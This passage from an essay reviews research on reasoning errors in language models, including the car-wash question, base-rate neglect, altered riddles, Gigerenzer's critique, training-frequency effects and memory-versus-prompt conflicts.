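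GPT-OSS-120B seems to have been right for this reason. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only +0.9, and the need for the car lowered its scores by an average of 2.5, a smaller drop than in four of the six models that got the question wrong. It was right only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason and the distance was 50 metres.

The reduction varies more than the invented example suggests. Two highly correlated curves have a similar shape, but the gap between them can still vary. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres and averaged 4.9 over all distances. In a version about replacing a flat tyre, the gap for Qwen3.5-27B was 4.1 at 10 metres but averaged only 0.2. The more secure finding is that distance strongly affected all seven models in all three errands that Li and colleagues tried, although each errand required the car.

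Their coffee questions differ from the car-wash questions in wording as well as in whether the car is needed. A typical coffee question does not mention a car, and the word "car" could by itself make "drive" more probable.

An additive pattern can still lead to right answers. Li and colleagues also varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the heavy item again had similar shapes, but the item lowered the scores so much that four of six models gave the right answer at every distance.

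### When the requirement does not apply

Someone who goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card does not need the car. A model that understands the original question should therefore change its answer for this errand. Li and colleagues call the size of the change selectivity:

selectivity = P(drive when the errand requires the car) − P(drive when it does not)

If a model recommends driving 95 percent of the time for a wash and 15 percent of the time for a gift card, its selectivity is 0.80. A model that always recommends driving or always recommends walking has a selectivity of zero. A test with only the car-wash question would give a perfect score to a model that always recommends driving.

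Li and colleagues wrote pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four of five trained raters agreed on the best action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred pairs passed, and ten models answered each version seven times.

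The table shows six of the models. "Required action" means the action needed to meet the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

| | Chose the required action when the requirement applied | Chose the same action when it did not | Selectivity | Correct when an object had to be there |
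|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 | not reported |

Llama 4 Scout had the lowest selectivity of the ten models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest and was the only model more selective than the human raters. The raters' selectivity is somewhat overstated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. The raters were also trained and may have read more carefully than the people in Rapidata's survey, more than a quarter of whom would have walked to the car wash.

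Most of the few requirements the models missed concerned an object that had to be at the destination. In these scenarios the ten models chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for every other type of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. Fourteen models showed a similar pattern on an older, larger set of questions by Li and colleagues, answering correctly 61.5 percent of the time when an object had to be there and 82 to 93 percent of the time for the other types. Accuracy on that set also rose from 70 to 84 percent when the misleading cue was weaker, for instance when the car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 metres.

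All ten models acted on an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same action after the edit removed the reason for it. It ranked first on the questions where the requirement applied but fourth on selectivity.

A model that acts on a requirement that isn't there may also be making an association-over-context error. People usually take a car to a car wash, so a model that recommends driving there for a gift card may be following that association despite the stated errand. Or it may generally prefer whichever option seems safer. Li and colleagues recorded only the models' choices, which fit both explanations.

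### Prompts that seemed to help

Jo tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away. Without extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving in 30 percent of runs when the prompt included facts about the user, such as that her car was parked in the driveway, and in 85 percent when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order. The model described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 of the runs where this format succeeded, and in terms of the person in the other three.

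Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the format on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked in all 100 runs when it was the main instruction, but in none of 20 runs inside one version of a long prompt from a real interview-coaching program and 6 of 20 inside another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to answer before reasoning. This is plausible, because in one response the model began by recommending walking and only then worked out that the car had to be there. But the long prompts differed from the short one in many other ways.

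Every errand in Jo's two studies required the car, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored 100 percent. A result from Wu and colleagues has the same problem. They found that telling a model to check whether a request is feasible greatly reduced its errors, but they scored only infeasible requests.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of their 100 scenarios. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, and R1 was already one of the most selective models.

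GPT-5.4's results are the most informative about the car-wash mistake. All the requirements it missed concerned an object that had to be at the destination. Correcting those answers would have raised its accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but each of the three prompts raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Telling the model to list the necessary conditions also made it act on absent requirements 5 percentage points more often.

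A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then acted on absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement applied, so a test of only those questions would not have shown the harm.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, reported much greater harm from similar prompts, and evidence that two models internally represented requirements they failed to act on. They drew their scenarios from the older set, in which the two versions of a question often differed in more than the relevant fact, so the smaller effects on the 100 validated pairs are a better guide to the size of the harm. Grading can also exaggerate the harm. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers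 to the edited scenarios against the requirements from the unedited ones, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

These results do not rule out that Jo's format works. Li and colleagues did not test it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among their four models. To find out, someone would have to test the format on both the car wash and the gift card.

### How similar is this to base-rate neglect?

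In both the car-wash question and the engineer–lawyer problem, a relevant fact has some effect, but too little. The need for the car weakens a model's preference for walking but doesn't reverse it, and the base rate shifts people's estimates by a little under half as much as Bayes's rule requires.

The two errors still differ in what a correct answer requires. In the question about Jason, raising the number of computer scientists from 25 to 75 should add a constant ln(9), or about 2.2, to the log odds, whatever the description says. The error is that the actual shift is too small. For the car wash, even a constant shift is wrong in principle, because the distance should not affect the decision at all. However, a very large shift would still produce the right answer at every realistic distance, as it did for most models with the heavy purchase.

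The resemblance is weak evidence that models and people share a process, because any process that combines two considerations and gives one of them too little weight would produce it. Attribute substitution fits the car-wash question better than representativeness does, since a person who chooses to walk may have answered the easier question of how to travel 50 metres. But a model that had completely replaced the car-wash question with the easier one would have given the same scores for the car wash and the coffee shop, and none of the seven models did.

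Human averages can also hide how individuals reason. If 71.5 percent of people say "drive", most people may notice the need for the car and treat it as decisive while the rest overlook it, with nobody giving it partial weight. Similarly, people may appear to give base rates partial weight on average because some use them fully and others ignore them.

Repeating the distance experiment on people would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose 99 percent of people would walk 50 metres for coffee and 20 percent would walk 3 kilometres. If 28.5 percent of people overlook the car and answer as they would for coffee, about 28 percent will say "walk" for a car wash 50 metres away and about 6 percent for one 3 kilometres away. If everyone instead lowers their preference for walking by the same amount, as the models roughly do, a reduction large enough to give 28 percent at 50 metres will give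 only about 0.1 percent at 3 kilometres. A study with 10,000 participants would easily detect the difference.

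## Does Gigerenzer's critique apply to language models?

Gigerenzer's critique excuses some of the errors found in language models, but not GPT-4o's answers about Jason or most of the wrong answers to altered riddles. His point that "probable" has several meanings applies to models much as it does to people. His claim that counts improve reasoning has not yet been tested well on the questions that models get wrong. His complaint that "representativeness" does not predict when people will make an error is even more serious for models, because a single word in the prompt can remove their errors.

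### Which errors depend on the norm?

Whether an answer counts as an error depends on the norm used to judge it, and researchers sometimes choose a poor norm. *Cognitive bias in large language models*, a philosophical paper that defends models with arguments like Gigerenzer's, gives an example. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to read a text about two drugs and choose one of five labels, four for statements about an interaction and one for no interaction. In the dataset, 85 percent of the pairs did not interact. Lin and Ng then replaced every medical term with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model would choose each label 20 percent of the time. After training on the full set, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" for these texts 72 percent of the time, which they scored as a bias of 52 points.

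But GPT-3 had learned that most pairs of drugs do not interact, and "no interaction" is the best guess when the text contains no other information. By that standard, 72 percent is too low. The supposedly unbiased figure of 20 percent also depends on an arbitrary set of labels, and would have been 50 percent if Lin and Ng had merged the four interaction labels into one.

The paper also discusses a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the task is to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logical choice is to turn over the ace and the seven, because only those cards could break the rule, but fewer than 10 percent of people do this. People tend to turn over the ace and the two, which is a good way to find out whether aces and twos go together if both are rare. Chinchilla, an older model, made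 the logical choice no more than about half the time in any version of the puzzle. It often turned over the two, so anyone who defends people's choice on these grounds has little reason not to defend Chinchilla's.

The defence does not work for Jason. Gigerenzer objected that participants in the engineer–lawyer experiment might not have believed that the descriptions were drawn at random. GPT-4o seems to have treated them as random draws, because its answer matched the base rate exactly for the uninformative description and neglected it only for the stereotyped ones. A problem with the sampling assumption, or with assigning probabilities to single events, should have affected its answers for both kinds of description.

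The philosopher David Thorstad proposes ways to rationalise several of the biases alleged in language models. He still thinks there is good evidence that models show framing effects, in which the answer depends on how the same facts are presented, and he considers these effects undesirable. GPT-4o changed its answer when Li and Rui replaced "indicate" with "compute", which looks like a framing effect unless "indicate the probability" means giving something other than a probability.

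### Which errors depend on the meaning of the question?

Models learn what words mean from ordinary writing, where "probable" often means "plausible". The connection between probability and resemblance is old. Hertwig and Gigerenzer note that the German word for "probable", *wahrscheinlich*, derives from a Latin compound of "true" and "similar", and that "likely" once meant "similar" in English. A model that ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" may therefore be judging plausibility, which is a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the researcher intended.

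Models also have reason to expect the material in a prompt to be relevant, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue people do with Linda's description. In another case from *Cognitive bias in large language models*, researchers placed tempting but incorrect code before a programming problem, and two models copied parts of it into their solutions. The paper replies that these models had learned mainly from helpful prompts and had no reason to treat this one as misleading. The same expectation could lead a model to look for an answer that uses Linda's philosophy degree and her protests.

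Hertwig and Gigerenzer's theory can be tested by changing the wording of the question. They predicted that people would break the conjunction rule about as often when asked how "believable" each statement was as when asked how "probable" it was. If models treat "probable" as "believable", swapping the words should barely change their answers, and asking them to bet on a statement should reduce the error.

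The table lists questions from earlier experiments, each with an interpretation that might justify the answer researchers counted, or might have counted, as wrong.

| Question | Reading that would justify the answer | Is the reading reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which statement is more probable? | "Probable" means "plausible" | Yes, in everyday speech |
| Bill: how much does he resemble each type? | The question asks about resemblance | Yes, this is what it says |
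| Jason: how probable is it that he is a computer scientist? | The descriptions were not drawn at random | No, since GPT-4o used the base rate for the uninformative description |
| Ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" | The wording is a slip | Yes |
| The cowboy who leaves on Monday | His horse has the name of a day | Just possible, and the researchers accepted it |
| The surgeon who is the boy's father | None that makes the surgeon his mother | No |

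The objection about meaning is therefore strongest for the Linda problem and the REHEAT question about Bill. It is much weaker for questions that state every relevant number, and it fails for most altered riddles.

### Do counts help models?

Counts help people with both kinds of probability problem, and they might help models too, because models learn from human writing. *REFER* (2025) makes this argument about prompts for a different task, summarising opinions. *CogBias* states that natural frequencies help models, but the study it cites is about syllogisms.

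The evolutionary argument for counts does not apply to language models. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that human minds evolved to handle counts gathered by experience. But a language model learns from text, which contains many percentages and textbook problems with worked solutions, so it may handle percentages just as well as counts. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, that counts make it easier to see when one group is contained in another, could still apply.

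*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) told Gemini and ChatGPT to use Gigerenzer's natural frequencies on a puzzle about a hidden card. Gemini converted one percentage into 100 imagined cases, kept the other percentages, and reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle correctly with percentages, then solved it again with 1,000 imagined cases. These few answers show only that a model can do the conversion, not whether it does better when the question itself states counts.

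Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared the two formats directly by writing new scenarios about tests of known accuracy and presenting each one both in probabilities and in counts out of 10,000. In one set of counts, 100 people have a condition and 90 of them test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 who don't have it. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, the small model Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. Jhang varied the base rate from 1 to 30 percent and measured how strongly the answers followed it. On this measure, 1 is what Bayes's rule requires and 0 means ignoring the base rate, so it is comparable to the share of the required change calculated for Jason.

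In preliminary screening, models already did so well on these problems that counts could hardly improve their answers, so a benefit as large as the one in people was impossible. Counts also shorten the calculation, as Jhang notes, so an improvement would not show why they had helped. The scenarios stated how accurate each test was, so models did not have to judge how well a person fits a stereotype.

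The question about Jason already gives the base rate as a count, since 75 or 25 of the 100 descriptions are of computer scientists, but it doesn't give the number of people in each profession who fit his description. If the prompt included that information, for example that 300 of 750 computer scientists and 25 of 250 humanities professors fit it, the answer would be 300 / 325, or 92 percent. The model would then no longer have to judge the description, and that judgment may be where the stereotype misleads it. A better test would keep the description and ask how many of 100 such people from the same group are computer scientists.

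### Resemblance or frequent text?

Calling a model's error "representativeness" is useful only if that explanation predicts something that "the model repeats frequent text" does not. The two explanations often predict the same answer. For example, a model could choose computer science as Tom W.'s field of study because he resembles a computer scientist, or because published discussions of Tom W. report that people choose it.

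An edited sketch of Tom would distinguish the accounts. It could say that he is highly creative, dislikes neat and orderly systems and has great sympathy for other people, while keeping his corny puns and the rest of the familiar wording. The table compares what each account predicts when the choice is between computer science and the humanities. People in the 1973 study thought the humanities had more students than computer science.

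| Sketch | Resemblance | Repeating the published answer | Size of the field alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tom W. | Computer science | Computer science | Humanities |
| Edited traits, familiar wording | Humanities | Computer science | Humanities |
| Original traits, new name and wording | Computer science | No prediction | Humanities |

If a model chose computer science for the edited version of Tom, it would be repeating the published answer. If it chose the humanities for that version but computer science for the reworded sketch, it would be following resemblance.

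Existing results suggest that each account is right about some questions. GPT-4o's answers about Adam followed resemblance, and it could not have copied them from a published solution, because Li and Rui wrote the sketch themselves. The wrong answers about the surgeon in the edited riddle followed the published solution and went against resemblance.

The text account is harder to test when it is about associations between words rather than stored answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o preferred the statement that a community leader who cares about his heritage also joins cultural preservation organisations. That detail fits the description of the man, but words such as "heritage" and "preservation" also occur together in text, so representativeness and word association both predict the error.

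The diagnosis program in *Counting Clues* uses only associations. It scored 52.7 percent on one set of questions, and the language model OLMo Instruct 7B scored 54.9 percent. The similar scores do not show that the model works the same way. That would be more plausible if the two made the same mistakes, especially on questions where the diagnosis that appears most often with the symptoms in text is not the one that fits the patient best.

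*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that at least some of what language models do is driven by representations rather than by looking up memorised material. Representations are internal states that carry information about something and help produce behaviour related to it. If GPT-4o has a representation of how well Jason fits a profession, it should give the same answer when his traits are described in different words, and changing that internal state should change the answer. An answer based on a memorised phrase would be much more sensitive to wording.

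*Meaningless is better* replaces words with meaningless strings, which cannot settle the question because it removes the stereotype and the familiar text at the same time. Even the edited sketch of Tom would not resolve Gigerenzer's main complaint, because the theory of representativeness did not predict that GPT-4o would use the base rate once the prompt said "compute".

### The ecological defence

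Most riddles on the internet have a trick. A model that gives a trick answer to anything that looks like a riddle will usually be right, so the habit suits the text the model learned it from. Gigerenzer makes this kind of argument for simple strategies in people. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) relies on a similar idea about text. It uses language models to generate tasks with the statistics of everyday problems, then builds models of human learning adapted to those tasks.

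Fascendini and colleagues reject this defence of the riddle errors. They agree that it is appropriate to associate riddles with tricks, but reply that a model still has to check whether the particular question contains one. They argue that the models do not evaluate the question's content, whether their habit counts as pattern matching or as rational inference.

That reply is too strong. The models gave a trick reading to 82.7 percent of the genuine riddles and 49.7 percent of the edited ones, so changing a few words made a large difference. For people, the share fell from 63.3 to 11.6 percent. The odds of a trick reading fell by a factor of about 5 for the models and about 13 for people. On average, the models gave trick readings more often than people did, and the edits affected their readings less.

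By Bayes's rule, a full defence would need misquoted riddles to be fairly common, as well as a strong expectation of tricks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 riddle-shaped questions have a trick, so the prior odds are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 people who meant to ask the genuine cowboy riddle would write "Monday" by mistake, the odds of a trick after reading "Monday" are about 0.1 to 1, and the literal answer is clearly better. If 1 in 50 would make that mistake, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the trick.

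Researchers could test this by telling models that half the questions have no trick and that every word is deliberate. A model that was allowing for misquotation should then answer most edited riddles literally, whereas one that reacts only to the form of the text should answer as before. The closest existing evidence counts against the defence, because the warnings that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave to smaller models improved accuracy only modestly. The success of Gemini 3.1 Pro also counts against it, because that model had learned the genuine riddles well and still answered most of the edited ones correctly.

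Fascendini and colleagues suggest training models on edited riddles to see whether the error becomes less common, which would provide another test. If the error also became less common on riddles the models weren't trained on, the original training text was probably too one-sided. If it became less common only on the training riddles, the models would have learned new answers without learning to check for a trick.

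An ecological defence also has to specify the right environment. The habit of giving a riddle's familiar answer suits the internet, but a chatbot's users may ask about situations that differ from the familiar version in one important fact. *Cognitive bias in large language models* itself says that researchers should study how models perform where people propose to use them. Recommending a court order is usually right for published cases about blood transfusions, but it would not help a hospital if the parents had already agreed to the transfusion.

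An ecological approach does not have to excuse the model either. *Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) proposes a "cognitive-ecological framework" for harmful biases, but looks for their causes in how models process information as well as in the training data. Some defences of people may also not apply to models. Suri and colleagues note that one proposed reason people use shortcuts is to save effort, but that patterns in language might produce the same shortcuts in a model without any effort-saving process.

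### Gigerenzer on AI

Gigerenzer does not defend language models in this way. In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors from paint bombs*, an interview with his old university, LMU, he calls ChatGPT "a statistical machine". The notes to an interview on El Podcast include the topic of why language models rely on correlations and not on understanding. They also mention his "stable world principle", that AI works well in settings such as chess and translation. A review of his book on AI, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2024), gives the example of repeatedly measuring the loads on a bridge to predict which ones would endanger it.

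The principle concerns whether the future will resemble the data, but most of the errors here occur because the models give too little weight to a stable fact. For example, cars need to be at the car wash today just as they did when the training text was written. Explaining the errors by "correlations" also has the weakness that Gigerenzer found in "representativeness", since it does not predict which models will respond to the word "Monday".

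### Comparing models and people fairly

A wrong answer to one version of a problem doesn't show that a person or a model is unable to solve it. GPT-4o did much better when the Jason question said "compute", and people do much better on the Linda problem when it asks for counts. It would be unfair to judge models by their best prompt and people by the original Linda problem, or the reverse.

People and models can also be tested under different conditions. In the riddle experiment, people spent about half an hour on six questions, while the models gave quick answers to one question at a time. Giving a model the same six questions in one conversation, with time to reason, would match the human conditions more closely.

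Other researchers have tried to test models and people under similar conditions. Vitali and Banaji used the wording of the original human study, but had to add a template for the answers because a chatbot can't move a slider. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 a profile matching each participant, but answering as a 50-year-old from Ohio is a task the real person did not have.

Small changes in how a model has to answer can affect its accuracy. In a later part of Jhang's study, asking for a weight with each of several estimates raised the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points. The request itself made the estimates worse, because using the weights to average them, instead of taking a plain average of the same numbers, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. A template that seems to only record a model's answer can therefore alter the result of a comparison with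 people who never had to fill it in.

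## What in training and inside the model causes the errors?

Language models sometimes follow a typical association instead of the facts in the prompt. The best-supported cause is how often an answer appears in training text, because researchers have produced such errors by changing only that frequency. Fine-tuning can strengthen related errors, although its effect differs from model to model. Researchers can push a model towards a stored association or towards the prompt by changing numbers inside the network, but no experiment has yet shown what leads a model to judge probability by resemblance.

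### The frequency of answers and tasks

A system that learns by predicting internet text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from Bayes's rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

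The first factor measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is in text. In a task with only one correct output, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, so frequency should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, which leaves wrong candidates with some probability. If a model estimates that the input fits the right answer ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 50 times as common, the model will rate the wrong answer five times as probable as the right one.

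McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of messages that were ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13 percent of those that were jumbled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it made mistakes, it often replaced an odd word with a more usual one, such as "Annathon" with "Annabeth".

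The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 was much better at ciphers that shift letters by 13 than by 2, and a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. McCoy and colleagues changed the questions and not the training text, so these results link errors to frequency but don't prove that frequency in training caused them.

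This explanation fits the cowboy riddle, where "the horse" is the frequent answer, much better than it fits the question about Jason. In the cipher, the model gives too much weight to how often the output appears in training text, which is something like a base rate. With Jason, GPT-4o gave too little weight to a base rate stated as a number in the prompt. The two errors are compatible because these are different kinds of rate, but a general preference for common text does not predict that a model will ignore a number in the prompt.

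Models that reason before answering are still more accurate when the correct answer is a more probable piece of text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. Whether a task was common or rare had little effect on accuracy, except on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than it did with first letters.

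*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 decoded a message of random words correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that better instructions helped most with uncommon letter shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. A rare task may therefore be hard partly because the model has not learned a reliable procedure for it.

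In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that frequency causes errors, because they controlled what the models learned. They trained models from scratch on pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens but differed in one part and in their endings. An example in ordinary language is "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The models saw one statement in each pair between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a model gave the more frequent statement's ending to the rarer statement, relative to how often it gave that ending to the more frequent one.

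This error rate rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. Every training statement was correct, and the researchers built the statements from randomly chosen tokens, so no category had a typical member for an answer to resemble. Frequency alone can therefore cause a model to answer without using the word that should decide its answer, even when representativeness plays no part. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on tasks in ordinary language, such as completing "Action speaks louder than" when instructed to end with "thoughts".

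The error rate also rose when the deciding part was a smaller share of the statement. That fits the edited riddles, in which one word is changed in a long, familiar text. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on both versions, whereas a model may never have been trained on a version of the riddle in which the cowboy leaves on Monday. Larger models also made more of these errors. The two Claude models fit this pattern on the edited riddles, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than either.

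An earlier paper on the same effect, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), proposes detecting it by deleting a condition from the prompt. If the model was overlooking that condition, the probabilities of its next words should barely change, and its selectivity would be close to zero.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models from before and after the later stages on three human biases. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure prize over a gamble that is worth more on average. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The decoy effect is a change of choice when an option is added that is clearly worse than one of the others. The bias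 score is the share of target answers on questions that invite the bias, minus the share on matched questions that do not. The table leaves out the decoy effect, for which the results were mixed.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 after instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 after instruction tuning and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
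| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5 after instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B after instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose with tuning. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score zero, so the untuned models' low scores do not mean they reasoned well. The comparison also does not show whether tuning created the biases or made existing ones visible.

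To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models, T5 and OLMo, on their own instruction data and on each other's. They ran each combination three times with different random settings and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained version had more similar scores than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases depend more on pretraining than on the instruction data.

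They measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model is closer to its own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

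The two studies are compatible. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both had belief-bias scores close to zero on valid arguments. After tuning on their original data, OLMo's score fell to −0.32 and T5's rose to 0.50, and most of the models tuned on swapped data kept the direction of their pretrained version. So the bias appeared only with fine-tuning, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. The swap tests the effect of instruction data experimentally, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining text because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. The grouping also reflects all 32 biases together, and stereotyping was only one of them.

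Li and Rui suspect a specific part of fine-tuning, the training of the reward model. For each pair of answers that people have compared, the penalty is

penalty = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer is ahead by 2 points the penalty is 0.13, and if the two are level it is 0.69. The formula contains one preferred and one rejected answer, so it takes no account of how common each kind of answer is. Li and Rui conjecture that the reward model learns to exaggerate whatever features separate the two, and that the language model then acquires the same habit. They attribute the correct calculations to a different part of the training material, mathematical problems with worked solutions. That would explain why GPT-4o used Bayes's rule once the prompt looked like an exercise.

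Li and Rui did not test this, and the argument has a gap. The formula compares two answers to the same prompt, not two professions, so it rewards taking the number of computer scientists into account if people prefer answers that do. The nearest evidence is the GPT-3 comparison in the table, where adding human feedback greatly increased the certainty effect but only slightly increased belief bias. Neither effect involves base rates. A direct test would ask one model the question about Jason before and after preference training.

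A third proposal is that models copy human errors from human writing. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, object that this only restates the finding that biased text produces biased output. They argue that models rely on the information they have without checking whether it is valid or fits the question, and they list neglect of base rates as one result. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

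### Conflicts between memory and the prompt

Models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the country's capital. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30 percent of the time. Larger models tended to do so more often (rank correlation 0.48).

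"Warsaw" is a sensible answer to that question because the prompt is false. The experiment measures which source of information the model follows, not whether it should. In an edited riddle, by contrast, the prompt is the only source for when the cowboy left.

How often the models answered from memory rather than from the prompt depended heavily on wording. Replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. Across six kinds of fact, it reduced memorised answers by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 models and raised them by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

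Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found a similar relationship in all five of its models when the prompt also made the stored fact relevant. The odds of following the prompt were 31 to 40 percent lower for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity. Both results are correlations, and popular subjects differ from obscure ones in other ways besides how often they appear in text.

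Fouilhé and colleagues looked inside the models to see where the conflict is settled. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the numbers from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. In all the model families, a clear preference between the two capitals appeared only in the second half of the layers. This shows when a preference becomes readable, but not what produces it.

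Other researchers have tested causes by changing the model's internals. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reviews several such experiments. Minder and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that can be adjusted to make a model rely more or less on the prompt. Jin and colleagues changed how much models relied on the prompt rather than memory by removing selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. However, a head's role is not fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work in which heads that promoted the answer from memory came to promote the one from the prompt, or the reverse, after a slight change in the conflict between the two.

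A knob of this kind might also help explain the car-wash results, in which the effects of the distance and the need for the car seemed to add together. But the knob experiments used stored facts that the prompt contradicted, and a preference for walking short distances is not that kind of fact.

### When an irrelevant word colours the answer

GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, which occurs when a word in the prompt influences the answer more than its relevance justifies. They wrote 109 prompts containing such a word, paired each with a matching prompt without it, and checked which answer was closer in meaning to the word. Without leakage, the answer to the prompt containing the word would be closer about half the time. Across the 13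 models, it was closer 61 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and similarity measure.

Adding the word to the prompt caused the answers to change, but Gonen and colleagues did not look inside the models to see how. They found that instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than the untuned versions, which fits the higher bias scores after tuning.

Many of these answers are not errors. The prompt doesn't rule out driving a school bus, and a person continuing a story about a man who likes yellow might reasonably use the colour. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) acknowledges that leakage could help keep a text coherent. The examples with idioms are more convincing. Given a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, GPT-4o continued a sentence about an injury the next day with "ankle", although the phrase has nothing to do with feet in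 that context.

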